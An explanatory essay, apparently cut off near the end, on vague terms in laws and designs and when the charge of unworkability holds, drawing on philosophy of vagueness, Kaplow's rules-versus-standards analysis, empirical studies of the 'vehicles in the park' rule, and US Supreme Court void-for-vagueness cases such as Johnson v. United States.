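# Vague terms in rules and designs, and the charge that a proposal is unworkable

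## What a vague term is, and how critics get from it to "unworkable"

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, in which competent people can reasonably disagree about whether the term applies even when they know all the facts. Philosophers' usual examples are "tall", "bald" and "heap". Laws, contracts, engineering specifications and company policies contain many more, such as "reasonable care", "high-risk" and "user-friendly". These words usually cause no trouble, because most cases are clear cases, in which nearly all competent users agree on whether the term applies. For example, a man two metres in height is tall, and a driver who overtakes on a blind bend at night without lights is careless.

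Opponents of a law or a design often point to cases where it is unclear whether a term applies, and conclude that nobody could carry the proposal out. This unworkability charge is familiar from disputes over traffic and criminal law, and it now comes up in disputes over rules for artificial intelligence (AI). It is sometimes correct, since one bad word can make a rule unworkable. But showing that a word has unclear cases is not enough to show that a proposal cannot work. The argument needs further premises, mostly factual claims that somebody has to check.

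### Vague, ambiguous, underspecified

In ordinary speech people use "vague" for several faults that have different remedies. The philosopher Scott Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls signing up for insurance at his job. The benefits officer asked whether he had children young enough for the policy, and he answered that he had two, both over 21. The officer said this was too vague, because the policy sometimes covered children up to their 26th birthday. But "over 21" is precise, since a birth certificate settles whether it applies. The answer was underspecified, meaning that it left open a detail somebody had to supply before anyone could act, in this case the children's exact ages.

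An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings, any of which may be precise. Roy Sorensen's entry *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who asks "Do I turn left?" and hears the passenger answer "Right." The answer could mean "correct" or "turn right," and both meanings are clear. The driver only needs to know which one the passenger meant, and the passenger can tell him without departing from ordinary usage.

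A vague term has borderline cases that more information cannot settle. A man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him to the millimetre does not change that. An explanation from the speaker does not remove the vagueness either. Someone who announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen has defined a new term for a purpose, perhaps a very useful one, but has not discovered what "child" already meant. Somebody has to draw a line or decide each borderline case.

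One word can have more than one of these faults. "Child" is ambiguous between offspring of any age and young offspring, and in the second sense it is also vague. Sorensen's example of sliding between the two senses is the argument that no child should work, every person is somebody's child, and therefore no one should work. Drafters can remove much of what critics call vagueness by picking a sense or filling in a missing detail, and a problem that one more sentence would fix is a poor reason to abandon a proposal.

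Breadth is also different from vagueness. David Lanius points out in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* that "person" covers children, retirees, pianists and millionaires, so the word is general but not vague. A tax on every person is broad, and limiting it to wealthy people makes it vague as well until someone specifies how wealthy they must be.

Plain ignorance can also look like vagueness. Sorensen imagines a boy whose appearance doesn't settle whether he is obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, check a chart of weight for height. Sorensen calls a case that such checks can settle a relative borderline case, because it is unclear only relative to some way of finding out. An absolute borderline case is one that no inquiry could settle. Lanius illustrates the same distinction with a judge who sorts documents into relevant, irrelevant and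 doubtful piles, then moves some out of the doubtful pile after further reading. Only the documents that remain there after she has done everything possible count against the word "relevant". A critic who produces an unclear case should therefore give some assurance that it would remain unclear after an ordinary investigation.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes borderline cases as doubtful ones that give rise to competing verdicts. A rough practical test for vagueness is therefore to give several competent people the same cases and the same facts, have them judge separately, and count how often they disagree. Asking one person is not enough, because some people are never in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness cites findings that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

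### The heap

Tradition credits the Greek philosopher Eubulides of Miletus with the paradox that made vagueness famous. Take one grain from a heap of sand and a heap remains; repeat this often enough and a single grain is a heap. The name "sorites" comes from the Greek word for heap. Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher, gives a version for motorists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*. Slightly shortened, it runs:

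1. A new tyre is not bald.
2. A tyre that is not bald does not become bald by losing one molecule of rubber.
3. So a tyre that has lost one molecule is not bald, and neither is a tyre that has lost two, or three, and so on.
4. So no tyre ever goes bald, and nobody can break a rule against careless driving by driving on bald tyres.

The conclusion is false, but every step before it looks true. Most people suspect the second step, but denying it seems to mean accepting that the loss of a particular molecule turns a sound tyre into a bald one. Some philosophers, including Sorensen, accept this and add that nobody can ever know which molecule it is. Others hold that in the middle of the series there is no fact about whether the tyre is bald. Endicott remarks that philosophers of law have shown little interest in solving the paradox, and traffic courts decide cases without a solution.

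The paradox explains why every sharp cut-off looks arbitrary. Suppose a legislature sets the minimum tread at 1.6 millimetres. A tyre at 1.59 grips about as well as one at 1.61, yet only the second is legal. A critic could make the same complaint about any figure, so it doesn't show whether 1.6 is a good choice. Judging that requires comparing 1.6 with, say, 1.0 and 3.0, looking at stopping distances on wet roads and the cost of tyres that drivers throw away early. There can be good reasons for choosing a cut-off to the nearest millimetre even if the choice of tenth is arbitrary.

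Diana Raffman, in *Vagueness in Law* (2016), argues that when a court has to separate cases that differ only by increments, the difficulty comes from the lack of sharp breaks in what the law is dealing with, and that lawyers are wrong to blame vague wording. If she is right, precise words only move the difficulty from the judge, who has to decide whether a tyre is bald, to the drafter, who has to explain why the minimum tread depth is 1.6 millimetres. Adding a middle category for doubtful cases does not help much either, because the drafter then has two boundaries to defend instead of one. Twilight lies between day and night, for example, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins.

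### Rules and standards

Lawyers call the two main kinds of norm rules and standards. The drafter fixes the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit of 50 km/h, while a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" gets its content when somebody applies it. Traffic law uses both because, as Endicott explains, careless driving takes too many forms for any single measurable criterion to cover. He also notes that lawmakers seldom use the plain vague words that logicians like. Statutes rarely forbid driving "very fast" or on "bald" tyres. They either give a measurement or use an evaluative word such as "careless", so drivers and courts must work out how much care one road user owes another.

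The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin concluded that such evaluative terms are not vague, because applying them requires a theory and the theory will draw whatever line is needed. Endicott returns to the tyre example to reply that any theory of careless driving that made the offence depend on one molecule of rubber would be a bad theory, so a good one would still leave borderline cases.

Rules have a fault of their own, which comes from using proxies. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the drafter cares about. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour stands in for "a safe speed", and the computing power used to train an AI model can stand in for how dangerous the model is. The fit is never exact. On an empty, dry road at dawn, the speed limit is over-inclusive, meaning it covers cases that its purpose does not require. In fog outside a school, it is under-inclusive, because driving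 at 45 is legal but dangerous.

*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), is the classic analysis of which form costs less. Rules typically cost more to create because somebody has to work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the court or official who later judges the act. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the norm will apply.

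Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 each time somebody has to work out what it requires, while a standard costs 10 to draft and 4 each time.

| Number of uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 50 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 100 | 200 | 410 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 4,010 |

The rule costs 90 more at the start and saves 3 on each use, so the two cost the same after 90 ÷ 3 = 30 uses, and the rule is cheaper after that. Parking produces thousands of disputes, so this is a strong argument for painted lines and posted hours. For something that happens a few times in a decade, the savings may never cover the extra cost of drafting the rule.

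Two things can delay the break-even point. First, a rule about a fast-moving subject goes out of date. If the legislature has to rewrite it after every 20 uses, at the full cost of 100, each batch of 20 costs 120 under the rule and 80 under the standard, so the rule never breaks even. Second, a standard can cost less to apply as it ages, because courts build up precedents that rule out some readings of the vague words. If the precedents from the first ten uses cut the cost of each later use from 4 to 2, the rule doesn't break even until the 80th use.

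The arithmetic leaves out some things that matter, including two that Kaplow discusses, behaviour and error. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas a standard's content is settled only after they have acted. But an over-inclusive or under-inclusive rule gives answers that are easy to find and sometimes wrong. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of detail. A rule can be a single number or a forty-page schedule, and people who ask for "clarity" do not always say whether they want the content settled earlier or want more detail.

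### Why drafters leave terms open

One advantage of an open term over a precise one is that it can make agreement easier. Legislators who disagree about the borderline cases can still vote together for a text that deals with the clear ones. Lanius writes that the US Supreme Court presumably chose the words "with all deliberate speed" in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, because they were vague. Agreement of this kind leaves part of the dispute to whoever has to apply the words.

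Drafters also use vague terms to leave room for cases they cannot foresee. In Lanius's account, the lawmaker saves time, gives general guidance, and delegates the hard cases to judges and officials who will know the particulars. He also takes from Endicott the point that vague wording can reduce the total amount of arbitrariness, because a lawmaker who sets an exact threshold without justification is being arbitrary, just as a judge with discretion can be. Endicott had gone further in his doctoral thesis, *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), where he argued that nobody could remove vagueness from law.

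Sorensen disagrees with nearly everyone here. He thinks that writers who praise vagueness have confused it with generality, and that the benefits come from broad words while borderline cases contribute nothing. He grants that relative borderline cases can be useful in law, because further inquiry resolves them in only one way. But he argues that absolute borderline cases, whose answers no one can know, do harm because a judge may not plead ignorance. She has to announce a verdict that she has no grounds to believe, and so, Sorensen concludes, she has to answer insincerely.

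Lanius reconstructs this argument step by step and rejects its premise that a verdict merely asserts a fact. A verdict also declares someone guilty or liable, and in hard cases it makes new law, so a judge can give her reasons honestly even where the law did not compel the result. She should not imply that it did, though Lanius concedes that judges may be tempted to. He also replies that Sorensen considers the value of vagueness only for judges. Legislators benefit from real borderline cases, because officials have discretion only where there is no hidden right answer to find.

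Lanius seems to have the stronger argument, at least about law. But the disagreement has limited bearing on the charge of unworkability, because Sorensen's complaint that judges lack candour when they decide borderline cases presupposes that they do decide them. A practice can be useless, or even slightly dishonest, and still work. Sorensen's distinction is still useful to drafters. If they only want breadth, they can often get it with precise words, and a vague term would then add borderline cases without any benefit.

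### The charge in four premises

Written out in full, the argument from vagueness to unworkability needs four premises:

1. The term has borderline cases.
2. Those cases will arise often, or will matter a great deal when they do.
3. Nobody can settle them in time and at an acceptable cost.
4. No repair keeps the purpose of the proposal.

If all four hold, a proposal is in serious trouble. If any of the last three fails, it does not follow that the proposal is unworkable. People can live with borderline cases that are rare and trivial, a competent tribunal can decide the others, and a drafter can rewrite fixable wording.

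The first premise is easy to establish. As Lanius observes, almost any vague expression has indefinitely many possible borderline cases, and expressions differ in how many actual ones they have. A critic with some imagination can invent puzzling cases for "murder", "employee" or "bridge". An argument that rests on the first premise alone therefore proves far too much, because it would apply to the law of homicide as well as to the bill the critic opposes.

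Logicians call that argument the continuum fallacy. People commit it when they conclude, from the lack of a sharp boundary between two things, that there is no real difference between them or that nobody may rely on the difference. It is also called Loki's wager, after a Norse story in which Loki bets his head with a dwarf and loses. When the dwarf comes for it, Loki agrees that he owes the head but insists that he never bet any part of his neck. Nobody can say exactly where the head ends and the neck begins, so Loki keeps his head.

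Loki's case is better than the usual modern versions. Every beheading passes through the disputed region, so his borderline case was certain to arise and would have mattered a good deal to him, as the second premise requires. His argument fails at a later step, because the parties could have named an arbiter to mark a line, or the dwarf could have given up an inch or so of what he had won and cut higher, taking only what was clearly head.

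Critics often show that a term is vague without showing how it affects the people who must follow it. Jeremy Waldron's *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* sets out a common objection to legal standards: predicates like "reasonable" or "excessive" make them vague, so they give people relatively little guidance and leave the individual unsure where she stands. The claims about guidance and uncertainty concern people, so one would have to ask people whether they are true. A driver ordered to keep to a reasonable speed knows that he may not do 120 past a school. Waldron tests the objection on a "reasonable speed" statute that came before an Ohio court in 1917, and holds that the rule of law does not demand determinacy and clarity at all costs.

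Evidence for the second premise must come from real cases. The best evidence is a sample that several competent people have classified independently, with an account of what depends on the disputed cases. Lawsuits make a poor sample because parties tend to settle the clear cases before trial, which leaves too many unclear ones. Past behaviour can have the opposite flaw and include too few unclear cases, because some people will deliberately arrange their affairs to fall within a norm's unclear area once it is in force. Endicott describes the people whom laws address as extraordinarily creative in fitting the law to their own interests. A critic who can show that such behaviour is likely has a serious point. Endicott's thesis also gives this critic some general support, since it tentatively holds that indeterminacies in the application of vague language are not trivial or marginal, but he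 is describing legal systems that function.

The third premise is about institutions, so the critic cannot establish it from a dictionary. The critic has to say who would decide, how long a decision would take, what it would cost and whether a second decision-maker would agree. Suppose a licensing office receives 1,000 applications a year and its examiners, working separately, disagree about 30. If a review panel needs two days for each, one panel can handle them all in 60 days. If the examiners disagree about 400 under the same wording, the office needs 800 panel-days, or nearly four panels sitting all year, and the critic may well be right.

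How quickly a dispute can be settled matters as well as the cost. Endicott notes that every legal system has tribunals for disputes over the effect of its language. When English magistrates and an appeal court disagreed over whether a poultry shed on iron wheels was a "vehicle", the appeal court's answer ended the matter. Tribunals suit disputes that can wait, but they don't help an engineer who must sign off a design on Friday, and the parties to a voluntary promise or an informal guideline may have no tribunal to go to. The third premise is often strongest when a term is borrowed from law but used without the courts that would settle its meaning.

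To establish the fourth premise, a critic has to try some repairs and show what each one loses. The drafter usually has several available, such as replacing the term with a number, adding a list of examples, exempting a class of plainly harmless conduct, or naming an official whose decision is final. Courts in some legal systems already repair every vague criminal statute by reading it to cover only the clear cases, so anyone whose case is doubtful goes free. Every repair has a drawback. A number will cover too many cases or too few, a list will go out of date, and the reading that favours the accused lets some real offenders escape. The premise holds only if such drawbacks defeat the purpose of the proposal, and showing that a repaired version is worse than an ideal one is not enough.

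### Four meanings of "unworkable"

The word "unworkable" is also unclear. A person who calls a proposal unworkable may mean that people cannot follow it, that officials cannot apply it consistently, that nobody can detect breaches in time, or that deciding case by case costs too much. A proposal can have one of these problems without the others.

Geert Keil and Ralf Poscher, in *Vagueness and Law*, connect legal certainty with the first two. A determinate law gives people a guide they can use and lets judges decide impartially. Whether people can follow a norm depends on what they can tell before they act. Even someone who cannot locate the boundary can usually stay well away from it, so the typical damage from a vague prohibition is that people, out of caution, give up lawful things too close to the doubtful region. Evidence of this damage would be a change in behavior, such as a firm dropping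 a product that the regulator would have allowed.

Inconsistency among officials shows up when two of them receive the same file and reach different results. Training, published decisions and a right of appeal can make officials consistent while ordinary people remain as puzzled as before. Officials who all apply the same poor proxy will agree almost perfectly and still be wrong.

Rule-breaking often goes undetected for reasons that have little to do with the rule's wording. A ban on owning more than ten grams of a substance is precise, but someone can keep eleven grams in a locked drawer without anyone noticing, while neighbours detect "unreasonable noise" at once even though the term is vague. If a critic complains that nobody could tell in time whether someone was breaking a rule, and a sharper definition would not help, the problem is with inspection and the solution is to improve it.

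Kaplow writes about cost. To object to a vague term on this ground, a critic needs to estimate how many times the term will be used and what each use will cost. High cost is the least serious of the four problems, because more money can sometimes solve it.

People in these debates switch between these meanings. A critic may show that two inspectors disagreed about a case, then claim that no company could comply, though the company in question may have been nowhere near the boundary. A defender may answer a complaint about detection by offering a better definition, which does not address the complaint. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. A review panel makes decisions more consistent but also more expensive. A numerical threshold is easy to follow and cheap to apply, but anyone who wants to evade it knows exactly where to stop.

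### Two patterns in the disputes

Sometimes critics call a vague term unworkable, the drafter replaces it with a number, and critics then call the number arbitrary. Each complaint sounds reasonable alone, but together they rule out anything the drafter could write, because a rule about something that varies by degree must have either a blurred boundary or a sharp one with nearly identical cases on either side. Raffman's diagnosis fits well here: the objector is really objecting to drawing lines through a continuum, which would also rule out speed limits and a voting age.

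Still, the two complaints do not always make a trap. They may come from different people, who need not agree with each other. One person can also hold both if the second is about more than the similarity of neighbouring cases. "Sixteen-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds are much alike" repeats the heap argument, whereas "This threshold misses half of the dangerous cases" is a claim about under-inclusion, with a number that somebody can check. It helps to ask the objector what wording he would accept, because a person who wants a workable rule can usually suggest some, or at least say which of the two faults he would rather put up with.

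In the other pattern, someone demands clarity only from one side's terms. A firm objects that "reasonable care" in a bill is hopelessly vague, while its own contracts promise goods in "satisfactory condition" and its lawyers litigate such phrases without complaint. Supporters of a bill do the same when they call an exemption for "legitimate research" a loophole but see no problem with their own term "serious harm". A reader can check for this by applying the same standard to every text under discussion, including existing law and whatever the critic proposes instead. If none of them meets it, the standard is too strict to distinguish between them.

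However, a critic can reasonably demand more precision from one text than from another, provided he can point to a difference in how the texts affect people. Criminal law is the clearest example. Endicott cites the principle that statutes should impose criminal liability only where they do so unequivocally, and no such principle governs a contract for the sale of furniture. A person who faces prison has a claim to more warning than a firm that faces a refund.

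## Two tests from law: vehicles in the park and "serious potential risk"

Researchers have measured how far people disagree about a short rule, most often a ban on vehicles in a public park. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented this example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He thought the rule plainly kept out a car, but he left open whether it kept out bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. On his account, a general word in a rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of borderline ones. Judges can decide the core cases from the words alone, but in the penumbra they have to bring in something else, such as the aim of the rule. This mattered to Hart because he was a legal positivist, meaning he thought one could find out what the law is without first deciding what it ought to be.

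Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that purpose matters even in the core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, yet it seems odd to say the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller's second example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow. Read literally, the rule covers only the passenger, because the man on the bench has not yet fallen asleep.

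In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) reads Fuller as insisting that the language of a rule could never determine any legal outcome by itself. Fuller's examples establish a weaker claim, that clear words can give a bad answer, and a reader has to know what the words cover to see that the answer is bad. The examples also show that people can disagree about cases that aren't borderline. Two people can agree that the truck is a vehicle but disagree about whether that settles the matter, and a sharper definition of "vehicle" would not help them.

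### What people say about dogs, shoes and canoes

Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida treated the Hart–Fuller dispute as a disagreement about how people actually judge, and tested it in four studies. They worked in Portuguese, mostly with Brazilians recruited through social media. In the first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run around barking at the customers. Each volunteer then judged four of eight cases. Almost everyone (97%) thought a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 96% still thought so when the dog wore a realistic pig costume. Only 7% thought a goldfish broke the rule, while 48% thought a guide dog did.

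The volunteers split over the guide dog because they disagreed about whether being a dog was enough to break the rule, not because "dog" is vague. Everyone agrees that a guide dog is a dog. A critic who attributes every split verdict to a vague term would therefore overstate the trouble with the wording. The owner still has a problem, but he could fix it by adding an exception for guide dogs.

The second study tested text against purpose more systematically, using four rules: no shoes in the house, no vehicles in the park, no sleeping at the station and no mobile phones in class. Someone who tries on brand-new shoes indoors breaks the words of the shoe rule without dirtying the floor, while someone who walks in with muddy bare feet dirties the floor without breaking the words. The 200 volunteers, about half of them with legal training, were much more likely to find a violation when the conduct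 broke only the text (a predicted probability of 62%) than when it broke only the purpose (22%). Those with legal training showed the same pattern. This favours Hart, though 62% is far from unanimous for conduct that the words plainly forbid.

Purpose seemed to count for more when the wording was unclear. The third study used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates messages to his phone under a law against sending text messages while driving. One group of volunteers judged whether the conduct fitted the words, another whether the person deserved blame, and a third whether the person had broken the rule. The third group's verdicts correlated about as closely with the judgments of blame (0.61) as with the judgments of wording (0.55).

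The last study, with 364 people, found that the form of the questionnaire could change the result. Volunteers rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. When the researchers asked nothing about blame, breaches of the text alone averaged 3.46 and breaches of the purpose alone 3.54, which is no real difference. When they also asked whether the person was morally to blame, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45. The researchers attribute this to people feeling free to judge the rule by its text once they can give their moral opinion separately. An agency measuring agreement among its inspectors could likewise get different results from two versions of a form. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that language models' verdicts on such cases follow people's closely but vary less.

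Kevin Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked about the word "vehicle" without mentioning a park. In one experiment, he asked 96 American judges, 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 201 members of the public whether each of 25 things was a vehicle. Some in each group answered from their own understanding of the word. Among these, all the judges counted buses, trucks and ambulances as vehicles, but only about 8% counted a pair of crutches. All three groups split roughly in half over a wooden canoe. Legal training and judicial experience did not reduce the disagreement. About 5% of the lay participants said that a vehicle was not a vehicle, so some of the disagreement was due to carelessness, as in any survey like this.

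Tobia also tested whether looking up "vehicle" settles cases like the canoe. He gave some participants a dictionary definition ("a means of carrying or transporting something") and others a list of words that often appear near "vehicle" in news reports, with sample sentences. Both groups saw a made-up word, "ailac", in place of "vehicle", so that they could not easily rely on what they already knew. Nearly all the judges who had the definition classed canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes as ailacs, while nearly all of those who had the usage data did not. Each tool increased agreement among its users on these items, but the two tools led to opposite answers. If the majority's ordinary understanding is correct, a person relying on either tool alone would be wrong in roughly one case out of every three to five.

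The reason seems to be that "vehicle" has a broad sense and a narrow one. Tobia had another group rate how "technically" and how "prototypically" each thing was a vehicle. The technical ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the verdicts of the dictionary users, and the prototypical ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the people with usage data. He suggests that a rule against "any and all vehicles" calls for the broad sense, and that a rule against "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" calls for the narrow one. If so, part of the disagreement about the canoe comes from ambiguity, and a drafter can remove that part with a few extra words.

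The largest collection of answers comes from an online quiz by David Turner, a programmer who wanted to show how hard it is to agree on rules for moderating online platforms. Players read the rule and some instructions for interpreting it, then decide whether each incident in a series breaks it. The incidents include an ambulance on duty, an orbiting space station and a broken wartime tank that forms part of a memorial. Dan Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, analysed the data and found that 36,902 players had given 9,432 different sets of answers. The most common set accounted for 11.7% of players and the next two for 8.5% and 6.5%. The median player gave exactly the same answers as 0.16% of the others. A popular comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, had called the answers crystal clear, but Luu points out that 88.3% of players did not share the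 commenter's position.

These players selected themselves. Most came from Hacker News, and people who enjoy arguing about definitions are probably more likely to finish a quiz like this. Luu expects the general public's answers to vary even more, which may be right, but we can't tell from this data.

His measure is also very strict, because two players who differ on a single incident count as disagreeing. Suppose a quiz has 25 questions and 92% of players give the same answer to each one, independently of their other answers. Then only about 12% will give the majority answer every time (0.92^25 ≈ 0.12). A figure like 11.7% is therefore compatible with quite high agreement on each incident. Agreement in the real quiz was certainly not that even. One reader whom Luu quotes noticed that the graph of answers to the individual questions was a smooth curve with no sharp drop, as one would expect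 if people put the boundary in many different places. But a park warden deals with one incident at a time, so the relevant figure for him is the share of people who agree about that incident.

So people, including judges, can agree almost unanimously about trucks and split evenly about canoes under the same five-word rule. This is good evidence that the rule has borderline cases, but not that they would cause much trouble, because none of these researchers sampled what people bring to parks. People bring bicycles every day, so it is worth stating in the rule whether they are allowed. The warden can decide about canoes when someone brings one.

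### When a criminal law is too vague to enforce

A warden's mistake about a canoe spoils an afternoon, but the same sort of doubt in a criminal statute can send someone to prison for years. American courts treat a criminal law that is too unclear as "void for vagueness" and will not enforce it, because the Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty without due process of law. The law professor Rory Little, writing on SCOTUSblog, quotes the Supreme Court's wording for the two ways a law can fail. It may deny ordinary people "fair notice of the conduct it punishes", or it may be "so standardless that it invites arbitrary enforcement". Fair notice matters to people who are trying to obey the law, and the worry about arbitrary enforcement is that police, prosecutors and judges will make up the content of the offence as they go along.

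The Court struggled for years with a clause in the Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984. Federal law forbids felons to possess guns, and the Act sets a minimum sentence of fifteen years for an offender who already has three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Johnson v. United States* explains that burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives count as violent felonies, as does any other crime that involves "conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Lawyers call this last part the residual clause because it covers crimes the list leaves out.

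The phrase looks no vaguer than "careless driving". The trouble came from a decision about what to apply it to. In *Taylor v. United States* (1990), a case about what counts as burglary under the Act, the Court had told judges to look at the legal definition of the earlier crime and ignore what the offender had done on the day. There were decent reasons for this "categorical approach". The Act refers to previous convictions, and a court that wanted to know what had really happened might have to reconstruct a twenty-year-old burglary from almost no record, because the offender had pleaded guilty. But a definition covers many different acts. One attempted burglar rattles the door of an empty warehouse at night, while another climbs through a bedroom window and finds somebody awake, and judges had to decide how dangerous attempted burglary was in general.

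### Four attempts to apply the clause

In *James v. United States* (2007), the Court held by five votes to four that attempted burglary presented a "serious potential risk" of physical injury. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion compared it with the nearest crime on the list, completed burglary, and reasoned that in both the danger comes from the burglar running into someone. He told judges to consider the "ordinary case" of an offence, because one can always think of a harmless exception. Even an attempted murder may involve a gun that the attacker doesn't know is unloaded.

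The next year, in *Begay v. United States* (2008), the crime was drunk driving. The majority accepted that drunk driving is dangerous but held that it did not count, because a crime had to resemble the listed ones in kind as well as in risk. That typically meant "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" conduct, though none of those adjectives appears in the clause.

*Chambers v. United States* (2009) concerned a man who had failed to report to prison. This time the Court relied on statistics from the US Sentencing Commission, which had looked at 160 cases of failure to report and found no violence in any of them. The Court ruled that the crime did not qualify. Alito agreed with the result but wrote separately that the clause had proved nearly impossible to apply consistently, and he urged Congress to replace it with a list of specific crimes.

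Then, in *Sykes v. United States* (2011), the Court held that fleeing from the police in a car did qualify. It compared the risk of fleeing with that of the listed crimes, cited figures on injuries during police chases, and confined the "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" test to crimes such as drunk driving, which people can commit without meaning harm. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the Court should admit the clause was too vague to apply and strike it down.

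Four precedents had done little to make the clause easier to apply. A trial judge faced with a new crime could look for the nearest listed offence, ask whether the crime was aggressive, or search for statistics, and Supreme Court precedent supported each approach.

### *Johnson v. United States*

In the fifth case, Samuel Johnson, a felon with a long record, had pleaded guilty to having a gun, and the government counted his earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun towards the fifteen-year minimum sentence. At first the parties argued only about whether that conviction qualified. In January 2015, two months after the hearing, the Court ordered a second argument on whether the whole clause was unconstitutionally vague, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Johnson v. United States*.

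In June the Court decided that it was. Scalia (2015) wrote for six of the nine justices in *Johnson v. United States* and found two sources of uncertainty in the clause. The first was that judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime, such as whether a person who tampers with a witness ordinarily offers a bribe or threatens violence. The Act gave no method for deciding this, and a judge could as well have consulted a survey, an expert or his own instincts. The second was how much risk made a crime violent. The listed crimes differ a good deal in how dangerous they are, so they did not provide a clear standard.

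The combination made the test unworkable. Suppose one judge imagines witness tampering as bribery and puts the chance of injury at one in a thousand, while another imagines threats and puts it at one in twenty. They may agree on how much risk is "serious" and still give opposite answers, because they are estimating the risk of different acts. No fact about the defendant could show either judge to be wrong, because neither was describing anything he had done.

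The government replied that dozens of federal and state criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk" or "grave risk", and that all of them would now be in danger. Scalia answered that almost all of those laws apply the phrase to what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion. The Court did not doubt that such laws were generally valid. Jurors who have heard how fast a man drove, on which road and past how many people have evidence for judging whether he created a substantial risk, even if they disagree about the answer.

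Some crimes obviously did present a serious risk, but Scalia refused to accept that a few clear cases could save a vague criminal law. He noted that the Court had once struck down a law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable. In American criminal law, then, a provision can have what Hart called a core and still fail because the uncertain area is too large or too hard to reason about.

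The Court also relied on its own experience with the earlier cases, which, as Little reports, led it to conclude that only "guesswork and intuition" remained. Scalia anticipated the objection that appeals are a biased sample and that even a clear statute produces some close cases. He was struck less by the lower courts' disagreement about particular crimes than by their disagreement about what to investigate and which factors were relevant. That is much more serious than the disagreement about the canoe, where people at least know that they have to look at the canoe.

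Two justices agreed that Johnson should win but did not agree that the clause was void. Clarence Thomas (2015), in *Johnson v. United States*, would have decided the case by ordinary interpretation, because he did not consider possessing a short-barrelled shotgun a violent felony. Anthony Kennedy also thought the offence fell outside the clause.

Alito, who six years earlier had called the clause nearly impossible to apply consistently, was the only justice to dissent. He accused the majority of transforming the vagueness doctrine and of discarding precedent, since the Court had rejected the vagueness argument in both *James* and *Sykes*. His main proposal was that, if the ordinary case was the problem, judges could drop it and apply "serious potential risk" to what the offender had actually done, as they did under many other laws. Courts are supposed to prefer a reading that saves a statute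 to one that invalidates it. He also thought that the clause was clear enough even under the categorical approach, at least for some crimes, and that Johnson's conviction qualified either way. Courthouse News quotes the end of the dissent, where Alito hopes that Congress can take the Court at its word that a longer list of crimes, or an end to the categorical approach, would solve the problem.

Alito and the majority disagreed less about the phrase "serious potential risk" than the outcome suggests. Both thought it could work if judges applied it to real conduct, but they differed over whether the Act allowed that and whether it was worth the considerable difficulties. Judges would have had to hold small trials about old crimes, often without witnesses, and a defendant could fairly complain that he had pleaded guilty years ago without knowing that the details would matter later. Scalia cited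 these difficulties as reasons for keeping to *Taylor*, and noted that the government had not asked the Court to abandon it.

Striking the clause down also had a drawback. The list of crimes remained in force, as did a separate provision for crimes that have the use or threat of force as an element, but dangerous offences that fitted neither, such as the car chase in *Sykes*, no longer counted. In *Welch v. United States* (2016), the Court made the ruling retroactive, so prisoners already serving the longer sentences could challenge them.

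### The same words elsewhere

The federal sentencing guidelines contained a clause with the same wording as the one in *Johnson*. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Court held that the guidelines were not open to this kind of vagueness challenge, because they only advise judges, who may choose a different sentence within the limits set by statute. The phrase was no clearer in the guidelines than in the Act, but the Court did not require the same degree of notice because the guidelines did not fix the range of punishments a judge could impose.

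*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) had the opposite result, although the wording was arguably better. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines, after two convictions for burglary in California. It relied on a definition of "crime of violence" that covered any felony that "by its nature" involved a substantial risk of physical force. The definition came without a confusing list of crimes for comparison, and force during the offence is narrower than injury at any time. The dissenters thought these differences were enough to save the definition. The Court held, by five votes to four, that it was still too vague, because judges had to imagine an ordinary case and then decide whether it was risky enough.

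A year later, in *United States v. Davis* (2019), the government tried Alito's repair. The law imposed long extra sentences for using a gun in a crime of violence, and its definition of such a crime was nearly identical to the one in *Dimaya*. Government lawyers gave up their earlier position and asked the Court to apply the definition to what the defendants had actually done. This was easier than it would have been in *Johnson* because the crime was the one on trial. A jury could hear the evidence about it in the same proceedings, and nobody had to go back to an old conviction. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the four dissenters, would have accepted this reading.

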